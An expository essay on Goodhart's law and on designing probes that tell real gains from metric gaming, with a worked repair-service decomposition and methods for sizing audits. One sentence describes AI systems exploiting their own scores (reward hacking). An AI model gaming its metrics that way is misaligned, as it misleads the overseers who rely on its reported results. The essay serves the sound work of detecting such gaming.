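# Goodhart probes: testing whether a rising metric hides a falling result

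## Why a metric can improve while the goal gets worse

Organisations, algorithms and AI agents often guide their decisions by a metric that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Schools use test scores to measure learning, and police forces use the share of crimes solved to measure public safety. The metric can improve while the goal gets worse. Donald Campbell's 1976 paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, reprinted as Campbell (2011), describes an employment office where this could happen with either of two metrics. When the office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, they gave quick, ineffective interviews and made poor placements. When the office rated them by the number of people placed, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, a tactic known as "creaming".

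The employment office is a *decision system*, meaning people, software or both that repeatedly choose actions under a measured target. Its *goal* is the result it exists to produce, which is usually costly or slow to measure (here, perhaps, people in jobs that suit them and last). The *proxy metric* is the number that managers or designers use in place of the goal to steer, reward or select. *Gaming* means raising the metric in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. An interviewer who rushes through applicants may sincerely believe the office wants this.

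A *Goodhart probe* is a test, specified before anyone knows its result, that distinguishes a real gain in the goal from a gain in the metric alone. The name is not an established term; the methods come from economics, auditing, medicine, software testing and machine learning. For the employment office, an evaluator might pick fifty people at random from everyone who came in, including those the staff sent away, and check six months later how many were in work. The evaluator would decide beforehand on the sample, the question and which answer would count as bad news.

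### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's law

The name refers to Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry he wrote himself, describes how the law began. In the early 1970s central banks started to target monetary aggregates, which measure the total stock of money, to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the aggregate whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

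The better-known wording is broader. It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart was not arguing against all targets, as the essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out, though Strathern's wording can sound that way.

Campbell proposed a similar law based on the evaluation of social programmes. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Police statistics illustrate both effects. Some departments raised their clearance rate (the proportion of crimes solved) by failing to record complaints, which corrupted the indicator. Others raised it by bargaining with burglars, who received lighter sentences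 for confessing to more unsolved burglaries. This corrupted justice itself, and the sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell cites believed that many of the confessions were false.

Campbell's evidence is mostly anecdotal, as he acknowledged. His most telling comparison is between Chicago's vote count and its census. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power. Hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until recently, so few people had a reason to distort it.

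In Goodhart's own account, the authorities who set a target also have a reason to make it look good, as do the people under it. The authorities want to show that they have met the target, and may ignore it when someone manipulates the outcome. This is a good reason to specify a probe in advance, since the people who interpret the result may also want it to be a success.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the failures called "Goodhart's law", which often occur together. The paper proposes no tests, but each mechanism suggests a different kind of test.

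In the **regressional** form, choosing by an imperfect measure means choosing partly for luck. The restaurant with the highest rating in town is probably good, but it has probably also had a lucky run of reviewers, so the meal will on average fall a little short of the rating. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. Scoring the winners again with a measure that played no part in choosing them reveals how far they drop.

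**Extremal.** The relationship between a metric and its goal can hold in the ordinary range and fail outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above the speed it was designed for, so a damage forecast based on its readings would be too low for the most severe storms. The test is to sample deliberately from the extreme end and compare metric and goal there, since typical cases would not reveal the problem.

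In the *causal* variant, intervening to raise the metric breaks its link to the goal. Pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another, because both depend on what they know and on how well they take tests. A teacher who drills test-taking raises scores without adding much to what pupils know. The earlier correlation between scores and learning was real, so no amount of historical data will reveal the problem. An experiment can reveal it by introducing the change in a randomly chosen half of the classes and measuring learning in both halves by some means other than the test.

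The *adversarial* variant involves another party with its own aims. The usual example is a story from colonial India (Manheim and Garrabrant call it "supposed") in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Campbell describes a better-documented case from Texarkana, where contractors who gave disadvantaged pupils extra teaching had their pay tied to gains on an achievement test, and taught the answers to specific items on the final test. To catch this, a tester needs a measure the other party cannot prepare for, such as questions that nobody outside the testing team has seen. When a trained AI system exploits its own score, researchers call it reward hacking.

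The division matters because the remedies differ. If a drop on re-measurement is no bigger than luck would produce, nobody is to blame and only the expectations need correcting. Luck is a poor explanation if the drop is larger, or if it appears only after the office announces a bonus.

### Metric equals goal plus error

The regressional effect is easiest to see with a small model. Write M for the proxy metric, G for the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the error, so that

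M = G + ξ.

Suppose that the goal G is equally likely to be 40, 50 or 60, and that the error ξ is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, independently of G. Three of the nine equally likely combinations give a metric of 60 or more: a goal of 50 with an error of +10, a goal of 60 with no error, and a goal of 60 with an error of +10. The average metric of these three is 63.3, and their average goal is 56.7. A manager who picks the top third by the metric therefore thinks the selected cases are 13.3 points better than the overall average of 50, when they are only 6.7 points better.

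The picks do worse than their scores on M suggest, even though nobody has gamed the metric. They are still better than average, so selecting on M was worth doing. The question is when selecting harder starts to make results worse.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same equation to examine what happens to G as we select a smaller and smaller top fraction of cases by M. The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

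- With normal (bell-curve) errors, large errors are so rare that the expected goal keeps rising along with the metric. The correlation between M and G among the selected cases does fade towards zero, but extremely slowly.
- With exponential errors and a goal that has an upper limit, the expected goal reaches a plateau. Pushing the metric further is useless but harmless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law.
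- With power-law errors, where enormous errors are uncommon but never negligible, and again a goal with an upper limit, the expected goal rises and then falls sharply. Among the top cases the correlation turns negative. This is their strong Goodhart's law.

The toy example reproduces the reversal if errors are rare and large. Suppose there are 900 cases, 300 at each value of G, and the error is zero except in 18 cases, six at each value, where it is +100. The top 300 by the metric are the 18 cases with errors, whose average goal is 50, and 282 error-free cases with a goal of 60. The average goal of all 300 is 59.4. A stricter cutoff that keeps only the top 18 selects just the cases with errors. Their average metric is 150, but their average goal is 50, the same as the expected average from random selection.

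Strict selection on the metric can do worse than choosing at random. If all 18 freak errors fall on cases with a true value of 40, the strict selection yields an average goal of 40. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove an extreme version of this, in which the expected goal can fall without limit if the tail of the error is thickest where the goal is lowest, even though the error averages zero at every value of the goal. Gaming plausibly produces this pattern, since the people with the least real success to report have the most to gain from inflating their numbers.

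Even a high correlation between metric and goal gives little protection when the metric's errors have a heavy tail. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no smaller a fraction of cases than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation over all cases. At a correlation of 0.9, the smallest group this allows is the top 49 per cent, and at 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-curve errors, by contrast, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation for a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to about one case in fifty billion before the metric stops being informative.

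So the safety of a metric depends on rare, large errors, and ordinary data contain few of those. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, for general-purpose AI systems, nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation becomes harmful, and they conclude that there should be a principled limit on it. They also think that optimisation plausibly becomes harmful by default, which is harder to establish. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent and adds a benign case, in which the metric stops carrying information about the goal but the goal still reaches its maximum. How often real systems fall into each case is an empirical question, but whatever the answer, somebody has to measure the goal among the top-scoring cases, and do it again as the pressure on the metric increases.

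### Effort moves to the measured task

In the toy example, each case had a fixed goal value and the manager only chose among the cases. But people respond to a metric, and their response can damage the goal even when neither luck nor dishonesty is involved. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper on employment contracts, treats this as a problem of divided attention. Teachers are supposed to teach curiosity and creative thinking as well as basic skills, but standardised tests measure only the basic skills. A factory worker paid per item controls both the number of items, which is easy to count, and their quality, which may be harder to measure.

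Their argument, roughly, starts with a worker who divides attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one, where the burden on the worker depends only on the total hours. Up to some number of hours, the worker is willing to work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how the time is split, so he can follow the employer's wishes. If the employer adds a bonus of any size for the measured task, the worker moves all his attention there, because an hour on the unmeasured task is just as burdensome without earning the bonus.

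The harm depends on how much the unmeasured task matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a contractor remodelling a house, where the homeowner can measure timely completion but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. They assume that a job with none of the unmeasured qualities is worth nothing. The best linear contract (a fixed sum plus a payment proportional to the measured result) is then a fixed wage with no incentive pay, even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk.

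That extreme result depends on strong assumptions. The same paper shows that the case for rewarding the measured task gets stronger when effort on one task makes the other easier, as it would if drilling arithmetic made mathematical reasoning easier to teach. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality carefully, which is what one would expect if the danger is real but manageable. The model can't be used to tell whether attention has shifted away from the unmeasured task in a particular office or factory, but it does help identify the work to check, which is any work that competes for the same hours and that nobody counts.

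In M = G + ξ, the bonus has linked the error ξ to the goal G. Hours spent raising the metric M are taken from work on the goal, so ξ grows as G shrinks.

### Three gains that deserve suspicion

Many improvements that a decision system reports take one of three forms, and each has an innocent explanation and a bad one.

Output may rise because of better tools or careless work. Suppose a workshop used to finish 100 items a week, 90 of them sound, and now finishes 120, 84 of them sound. Output has risen by a fifth, but there are fewer usable items. In the classic examples from Soviet industry, which Campbell repeats, a nail factory with a target for weight made the largest nails, and one with a target for the number of nails made the smallest.

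Higher scores may come from skill or from *task avoidance*, which means raising a score by declining, excluding or not finishing hard cases. If 100 cases arrive and an office attempts them all and resolves 70, its success rate is 70 per cent. If it turns away the 40 hardest and resolves 54 of the remaining 60, its success rate rises to 90 per cent, but 16 fewer people have their problem solved. Its *coverage*, the share of all arriving cases that it attempts, has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent. The employment office raises its score in the same way by creaming, as does a police officer who records complaints only after someone has solved them.

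A firm can lower its costs by becoming more efficient or by weakening its checks. A *check* is any step that can reject bad work before it counts, such as a test, review, inspection or audit. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 items are faulty and inspectors catch 40 of them. If the firm halves inspection time and inspectors then catch only 20, it saves on wages, but the number of faulty items reaching customers rises from 10 to 30. The number of rejected items also halves, so a manager who treats rejections as a sign of poor workmanship will conclude that quality has improved.

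In all three cases, a dashboard (a screen or report of current figures) that shows only the metric will look the same under the innocent explanation and the bad one, because M = G + ξ is one equation with two unknowns, the goal G and the error ξ. A 10-point rise in M could come from a 10-point rise in G with no change in the error, or from a 5-point fall in G with a 15-point rise in the error. Updating the chart every hour does not help, and neither does a longer history, because the older data come from a time when the pressure on the metric was different.

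The usual response is to add more metrics. Campbell noted that many commentators, including himself, had assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, but that Ridgeway, an earlier critic of performance measures, doubted it. The equation suggests why both views could be partly right. Every extra proxy adds an equation but also an unknown error, and if the system can shift that error as easily as the first, there are still more unknowns than equations. An extra measure helps when the system cannot shift its error. At Texarkana, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the test.

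## Writing down the goal and splitting the gain into its causes

Much of the work in a Goodhart probe comes before there is a gain to test. The evaluator has to decide what the goal means and which cases count, because both are easy to change later to fit a good result.

### What to write down before the metric moves

The first step is to write down the goal in words that let an outsider judge whether a single case meets it. For example, a hypothetical appliance repair service that logs each request as a ticket could write, "Thirty days after the service closed the ticket, the appliance works and the customer has not had to call again about the same fault." "Customers get excellent repairs" would be too vague to judge a ticket by. A simple way to test the wording is to give the statement and twenty closed tickets to two people with no connection to the service. If they often disagree about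 which tickets meet the goal, the wording needs more work.

Sometimes people disagree about the goal itself. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a committee whose members want different things. There may be no metric that tracks what all of them want, and a compromise that ignores the conflict can produce incoherent incentives. Manheim thinks an openly negotiated goal that is merely acceptable is better, and that using an incoherent metric is often worse than doing nothing. The repair service has to decide whether its goal is to repair as many appliances as it can or as many as it can per hour of work. How to judge the figures below depends on that choice.

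Next, the evaluator lists the easiest ways to raise the metric without serving the goal. Manheim calls this "pre-gaming" and compares it to a pre-mortem, in which planners imagine that a project has already failed and work out why. The best people to ask are those who do the work, because, as Manheim observes, employees almost always analyse the system that rewards them. The easiest ways matter most because people and optimising software are likely to find them early.

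Each route on the list needs a trace, meaning something that would look different in the records if someone had taken it. Manheim's example is a sales target that encourages pushy selling, which would become visible in fewer repeat sales or less satisfied customers. For the repair service, the list might look like this:

| Cheap way to raise the metric | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|
| Decline hard tickets, or leave them open | More tickets arrive than the service attempts, and easy tickets make up more of those it attempts |
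| Patch the fault so that it passes inspection but soon returns | The same customer calls about the same appliance within weeks |
| Inspect less, or more leniently | The old inspection, repeated on new work, rejects more than the new one |
| Split one fault into several easy tickets | Tickets per appliance go up |
| Mark failed repairs as successes | Ticket records disagree with what customers report |
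| Book hours to some other account | Payroll hours exceed the hours logged against tickets |

Someone who marks failures as successes sets the number directly and changes nothing else in the system. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. It may leave no trace in the service's own records, so the evidence has to come from outside those records.

Manheim warns against going too far with rules that ban every route on the list. If a school notices that rewarding classroom hours discourages lesson planning, it could also require a set number of planning hours, but teachers would then lose the freedom to choose the activities that help their own pupils most. A list of traces lets the evaluator watch for gaming without dictating how anyone does the job.

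The evaluator also fixes the denominator, the number that the metric divides by. It should include every case that arrived, logged before anyone decides whether to take it on. Some exclusions are reasonable, such as duplicate requests, but the rule for them has to be set in advance and applied by someone who doesn't know how the case turned out. Tickets still open after a set number of days count as not fixed. The arrival log should also record whether each ticket is "easy" or "hard", because a repairer who can relabel tickets afterwards can hide which ones the service avoided. Anyone who controls the log can still game this denominator. The police departments in Campbell's paper that failed to record complaints were shrinking it, so a sudden fall in arrivals is worth investigating too.

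Finally, before anyone starts optimising, the evaluator records the current checks, including a dated copy of the inspection checklist, the pass mark, the share of jobs inspected and who inspects them. If the check is a piece of software, the evaluator saves the exact version. This record allows someone to run the old check on new work later. Without it, there may be no way to tell whether a rise in the pass rate came from better repairs or an easier inspection.

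### A repair service that improves from 79 to 93 per cent

Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive in a month, 600 easy and 400 hard. At first the service attempts all of them, and its repairs work on 90 per cent of the easy tickets and 50 per cent of the hard ones. It submits every attempt as a fix, and its check rejects 80 per cent of the bad fixes and none of the good ones. Reported success is the number of accepted fixes divided by the number of tickets attempted.

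Some time later another 1,000 tickets arrive in the same mix. The service now attempts all 600 easy tickets but only 100 of the hard ones. It fixes 88 per cent of the easy tickets and still 50 per cent of the hard ones, and the check rejects only 40 per cent of bad fixes. (Fractions of a ticket are averages over many such months.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets that arrived | 1,000 | 1,000 |
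| Tickets attempted (easy + hard) | 600 + 400 | 600 + 100 |
| True fixes (easy + hard) | 540 + 200 = 740 | 528 + 50 = 578 |
| Bad fixes | 260 | 122 |
| Bad fixes that the check accepts | 52 | 73.2 |
| All accepted fixes | 792 | 651.2 |
| **Reported success** (accepted ÷ attempted) | **79.2%** | **93.0%** |
| Accepted ÷ arrived | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| True fixes ÷ arrived | 74.0% | 57.8% |

Reported success has risen by 13.8 points while 162 fewer customers have a working appliance. Using the fixed denominator alone turns the rise into a fall, from 79.2 to 65.1 per cent. This requires only the arrival log, but it doesn't show what caused the 13.8-point rise.

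To find out, the evaluator starts from the "before" figures and makes one change at a time, recalculating reported success after each:

| Change | Attempted | True fixes | Bad fixes accepted | Reported success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 740 | 52 | 79.2% | |
| Avoid 300 hard tickets | 700 | 590 | 22 | 87.4% | +8.2 |
| Fix 88% of easy tickets instead of 90% | 700 | 578 | 24.4 | 86.1% | −1.4 |
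| Reject 40% of bad fixes instead of 80% | 700 | 578 | 73.2 | 93.0% | +7.0 |

None of the gain comes from better repairs. Workmanship got slightly worse, which correctly lowered the metric. The weaker check added 7.0 points without changing any repairs. The harm divides among the causes differently from the metric's gain. Avoiding tickets accounts for 150 of the 162 lost true fixes, and poorer workmanship accounts for the other 12.

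Suppose the service also cuts its agent-hours (the hours its repairers work, whether they are people or programs) from 1,000 to 500. Accepted tickets per hour rise from 0.79 to 1.30, or by 64 per cent, and true fixes per hour rise from 0.74 to 1.16. The service has made a real gain, but overstated it, if the agreed goal was repairs per hour of work. It has done worse if the goal was working appliances for the people who asked. The goal had to be agreed first because these figures can't show which goal is the right one.

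Even the rise in true fixes per hour may not come from faster work. If an easy ticket takes 0.5 hours and a hard one takes 1.75, dropping 300 hard tickets saves 525 hours by itself. At its old pace, the service would then have needed only 475 hours, so taking 500 means it worked slightly slower.

### Why the split depends on the order

The contributions in the second table depend on the order of the changes. Suppose the evaluator weakens the check first, then lowers the quality, then removes the hard tickets. The weaker check then accounts for +10.4 points, lower quality for −0.5 and avoidance for +3.9. The total is still 13.8, but the largest contribution now comes from the weaker check instead of avoidance.

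Both calculations are correct. Under the strict check, the service gets 92 per cent of easy tickets accepted but only 60 per cent of hard ones, so dropping hard tickets raises the average a lot. Under the lenient check, the figures are 96 and 80 per cent because most failures on hard tickets pass anyway, so dropping those tickets raises the average less. The gains from the two tricks partly overlap, and the overlap is counted towards whichever trick comes first in the calculation. A manager who wanted to play down one trick could therefore put it second.

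Demographers met this problem long ago. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe the solution that Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published in 1955. A typical question was how much of the difference between two populations' death rates was due to one of them being older. Her method divides the difference into a part due to composition (who is in each population) and a part due to rates (how often people of the same kind die), and it favours neither population because it weights each part by the average of the two:

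composition part = sum over groups of (average rate × change in share)

rate part = sum over groups of (average share × change in rate)

For the repair service, the groups are easy and hard tickets, the shares are each group's percentage of attempted tickets, and the rates are the percentages accepted. The easy share rises by 25.7 points, from 60 to 85.7 per cent, and the hard share falls by the same amount. Over the two periods, the average acceptance rate is 93.6 per cent for easy tickets and 70 per cent for hard ones, so the composition part is 25.7 × (0.936 − 0.700), or 6.07 points. Acceptance rises by 3.2 points for easy tickets and 20 points for hard ones. Weighting these rises by the average shares, 72.9 and 27.1 per cent, gives a rate part of 7.76 points. The two parts add up to the whole rise of 13.83 points.

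An evaluator can calculate this from the service's ordinary records, without knowing how many repairs worked. As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, the method needs only shares and rates, not individual records, so it also works where customers' details are private. But it doesn't explain why acceptance rose. The service still fixes exactly half of the hard tickets it attempts, even though their acceptance rate went from 60 to 80 per cent. A manager who saw only the acceptance rates would conclude that the service had become much better at hard tickets. To separate skill from leniency, the evaluator needs an independent judgement of which repairs worked and a measurement of how many bad repairs the check catches.

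Kitagawa's split is also useful when a metric has hardly moved, since two large changes can cancel out. *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* applies it to the number of dengue cases per 100,000 people per year, which rose by 24.58 between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024. Changes in the population's age structure lowered the rate by 19.33, since dengue is much rarer among older people. Rising rates within age groups raised it by 43.91, so the overall rate showed little more than half of that increase.

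### Averaging over every order

With three causes or more, the evaluator can work through every possible order and average the results. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain the method, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint surplus fairly among players. Three causes have six orders. In two of them the weaker check comes first and adds 10.4 points, and in two it comes last and adds 7.0. In one it follows only the avoidance of hard tickets and adds 6.3, and in one it follows only the drop in quality and adds 10.9. The average uses weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 and comes to 8.7 points. The same calculation for the other causes gives:

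| | Avoided hard tickets | Lower quality | Weaker check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, then quality, then check | +8.2 | −1.4 | +7.0 | +13.8 |
| Check, then quality, then avoidance | +3.9 | −0.5 | +10.4 | +13.8 |
| Average of all six orders | +6.0 | −0.9 | +8.7 | +13.8 |

The averaged contributions always add up to the total. Paglino (2026) proves this in *The groupwise decomposition*, which uses the same weights to work out how much different groups of people contribute to a gap in life expectancy. Audoly and colleagues add that a factor that never affects the outcome gets a contribution of zero, and that no other method has both properties while also treating all orders alike and scaling in proportion to the outcome. Each new cause doubles the number of combinations to calculate, so three causes need eight versions of the metric and ten need 1,024, though causes that naturally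 move together can count as one.

Li (2017), in *Rate decomposition for aggregate data using Das Gupta’s method*, describes a related method by the demographer Prithwis Das Gupta and contrasts it with this kind of averaging. The contrast seems overdrawn, since the formula Li prints for factors multiplied together has the same weights. With two factors, the contribution of each is its change multiplied by the average of the other's starting and ending values. For example, accepted tickets per hour is tickets attempted per hour (up from 1.0 to 1.4) times reported success (up from 0.792 to 0.930). Of the 0.51 rise, 0.34 comes from attempting more tickets per hour and 0.17 from higher reported success.

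Averaging divides the overlap among the causes, which hides it. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, prefers to report each cause's effect alone and list the interactions separately. Kitagawa also had a version like this. For the repair service, it gives +8.2 for composition, +9.9 for acceptance rates and −4.3 for the interaction between them. With two causes, this is arguably the more honest report, because readers can see from the −4.3 that the two changes partly duplicate each other. With five causes, there could be 26 interaction terms, and most readers would be better off with the averages.

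### Intent and unlisted causes

A split can't show intent. The 6.0 points for avoidance would be the same if repairers were dodging difficult work, if a manager had told them to, or if the service had passed 300 hard tickets to a specialist firm that repaired every one. In the last case customers may be better off, so someone has to find out what happened to those tickets. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* uses Kitagawa's method to compare deaths among women and men, and notes that the decomposition is arithmetic, identifies no mechanism and can't separate real differences in risk from differences in how doctors fill in death certificates. Similarly, a repair service's split can't separate real differences in repairs from differences in how people decide to tick the box marked "fixed".

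Unlisted causes are a worse problem, because the split can look complete without them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the same averaging to explain why a machine-learning model performs differently on new data, and divides the whole change among a set of candidate causes. If a real cause is missing from such a set, the split assigns its effect to a listed cause instead of leaving it unexplained.

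The repair example could contain a case of this. The service cut the number of hard tickets it attempted from 400 to 100, and its success rate on them stayed at 50 per cent. If it kept the easiest 100, that rate should have gone up. A steady rate would then mean that workmanship on hard tickets had got worse, and the split would miss this because "hard" is too broad a category. Finer categories in the arrival log would help. It would also help if the evaluator recalculated reported success from the measured inputs and compared it with the published figure. If the inputs give 93 per cent and the dashboard shows 96, the three-point gap is due to measurement error or to a cause missing from the list. A perfect match is weaker evidence, since two missing causes can offset each other.

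The method is also hard to apply when a whole group disappears. If the service stopped attempting hard tickets, they would have no "after" acceptance rate, and Kitagawa's averages could not be calculated. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses a similar problem for a model trained on data from one American state, such as West Virginia, and used in another, such as Maryland. It compares the model's error rates in the two states on a common mix of cases, and counts the move from the old mix to the common mix and the move from the common mix to the new one as separate steps. For the repair service, the common mix would contain only easy tickets. The evaluator would compare acceptance rates on those and report the missing hard tickets separately.

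### Which probe to run first

An evaluator rarely has time to investigate every cause at once. Manheim advises spending effort on designing a metric in proportion to its importance, its potential impact and the likelihood that someone will manipulate it. A similar rule works for choosing a probe. For each suspected cause, the evaluator asks how much of the gain it could explain, how easily someone could have produced that part by gaming, and how much harm would follow if people wrongly treated that part as real. The evaluator starts with causes that rank high on all three. When the rankings conflict, the evaluator should usually start with the cause that could lead to the most harm.

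The evaluator at the repair service would have to choose which cause to investigate first before knowing the true number of fixes, using only the Kitagawa split from the records. Higher acceptance rates explain 7.8 points of the gain and the change in composition explains 6.1, so size slightly favours starting with the inspection. But if any repairer can decline a ticket and only a supervisor can change the inspection, avoiding tickets is easier, which favours starting there. The service also left 300 people's tickets unattempted, whereas if the whole rise in acceptance rates is false, it amounts to about 39 bad repairs that customers believe are good (3.2 per cent of 600 easy tickets and 20 per cent of 100 hard ones). The evaluator should therefore investigate the avoided tickets first.

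The order would probably be different for a firm that repairs gas boilers. If the firm declines a repair, the customer has a cold house and can call someone else, but a customer whose bad repair passed inspection may not know that anything is wrong.

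## Getting a measure of the goal that the system does not influence

The repair example relied on knowing how many repairs had really worked, which the service's own records can't show. Four common methods provide a measure of the goal that the service cannot influence.

### Audits, outcomes, held-out tests and comparison groups

An *audit sample* is a set of randomly drawn cases that someone outside the system's influence judges against the goal. For the repair service, an independent engineer might visit 200 customers picked at random from the arrival log. Audits are fairly quick and suit any work that an expert can judge. The evaluator should draw the sample after the service has closed the tickets, so that repairers can't take extra care over the repairs the engineer will check.

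The engineer should also judge blind, without knowing whether a repair came from before or after the change. An auditor who has heard that the new process is sloppy will probably find more faults in it, and one whose client paid for the new process may find fewer. To prevent this, the evaluator removes names and dates and mixes old and new work in one batch. Mixing also keeps the comparison fair if the auditor has become stricter over the years. It is easy to mix code, documents or photographs, which don't change over time, but harder to mix washing machines, because the older repairs have had another six months of wear. If the batch contains equal numbers of old and new cases, the evaluator can ask the auditor at the end to guess which are which. If much more than half of the guesses are right, the blinding failed.

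Real outcomes that take time to appear are harder to fake. A customer whose machine breaks down again will complain even if it passed every item on the inspection checklist. But these outcomes arrive late, other things affect them, and some customers never answer the follow-up call. If dissatisfied customers are the least likely to answer, the result will look better than it is, so the evaluator should also recalculate it with every missing answer counted as a failure.

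A *held-out test* is one that the system never sees and that nobody uses to steer it, such as a sealed exam paper or a hidden set of tests for an AI agent that writes code. It is easy to repeat, but it becomes less reliable with use, because managers who act on the score are steering by it, which makes the test another proxy metric. Faults that both the held-out test and the visible test miss also stay hidden.

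The fourth option is a long-running comparison group. The service would randomly assign, say, 5 per cent of arriving tickets to the old process and keep them out of the optimisation. Somebody still has to audit both groups, but comparing them shows what would have happened without the optimisation. If results are falling only because new appliances are harder to repair, they will fall in both groups. However, customers in the comparison group miss out on any real improvement, and repairers who work on both kinds of ticket may carry habits from one to the other.

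A sensible combination for the repair service would be audits every few months and a call to every audited customer after thirty days. A comparison group is worth the extra effort when conditions change a lot for other reasons.

### How many cases to audit

Suppose that 92 per cent of work was correct before a change, and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 88 per cent. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two proportions and n the number of cases audited in each period. The difference between the two audit results has a variance of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone produces.

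The evaluator then chooses two risks. At 5 per cent significance, the audit raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, which means ignoring any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. At 80 per cent power, the audit detects a real fall of the stated size four times out of five, which requires the true difference to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

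n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 92 to 88 per cent:

n = 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.1056) / 0.0016 ≈ 880

So the evaluator needs about 880 audited cases in each period, or 1,760 in total. The size of the fall matters most because the formula squares it. Detecting a fall to 84 per cent takes about 256 cases per period, while a fall to 90 per cent takes about 3,210. At the repair service, true fixes fell from 74.0 to 57.8 per cent of arrivals, which 131 audits per period would have been enough to detect. A comparison group that receives 50 tickets a month would need a year and a half to reach 880.

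Stratifying the sample by difficulty reduces the number of audits needed. The evaluator takes each case's label, "easy" or "hard", from the arrival log, samples the two groups separately, and weights the results by each group's share of arrivals. Suppose 60 per cent of cases are easy, and correct work falls from 98 to 96 per cent on easy cases and from 83 to 76 per cent on hard ones, so the overall rate again falls from 92 to 88 per cent. If each group's share of the sample matches its share of arrivals, the number of audits needed per period drops from 880 to about 806, because the sample can no longer contain too many easy cases by luck. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the hard cases. If the evaluator draws about three-fifths of the sample from them, about 680 audits per period are enough, 23 per cent fewer than the original 880.

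### Stretching expert labels with automatic ones

Often an automatic check has already scored every case, and only the expert judgements are scarce. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, present it as a general method, and note that its simplest version, for estimating an average, is close to a long-established technique in survey sampling:

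estimate = average automatic score on the unaudited cases − average of (automatic score − expert score) on the audited cases

The second term measures how much the automatic check overstates the success rate, so subtracting it corrects the estimate. After the repair service's change, for example, its check accepts 65.1 per cent of all arriving tickets as fixed. (Tickets that the service never attempted count as not fixed on both measures.) If experts audit a random sample and find that the check overstates this share by 7.3 percentage points, the corrected estimate is 57.8 per cent, which is the true figure.

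The uncertainty is smaller than with experts alone, because the check and the experts agree on most tickets and their disagreements vary less than the repairs do. The 95 per cent interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the disagreements / audited cases + variance of the automatic scores / unaudited cases)

With 200 audited tickets and 10,000 unaudited ones, the margin is ±3.7 points. The 200 expert judgements alone would give ±6.8 points, and the experts would have to audit about 670 tickets to reach ±3.7 without the unaudited ones.

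The estimate is right on average even if the check is badly biased. A poor check can make the interval wider than the experts' labels alone would, so *PPI++* (2023) adds a tunable weight on the automatic scores. With the weight tuned, the method is essentially never worse than using only the expert labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight.

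The method requires the audited and unaudited cases to come from the same population. If supervisors send the experts the tickets that look suspicious, the correction will be too large. Most work that applies the method to AI evaluation assumes that earlier results do not influence which cases the experts see, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer versions relax this assumption. A Goodhart probe also needs new expert labels for each period, because a correction reflects the check and the repairers' behaviour at the time it was measured. If the repairers have since learned what the check misses, the old correction will be too small.

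*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many expert ratings are needed when large language models (AI systems that read and write text) rate every item and human experts rate some. If a study using only expert ratings would need n* of them, and the automatic ratings explain a share R² of the variation in the expert ones, the study still needs at least n*(1 − R²) expert ratings, however many automatic ratings it adds. With n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, that minimum is 60, and rating 2,000 items automatically reduces the requirement to 65. For the 880 audits above, the same R² would give a minimum of 264 per period.

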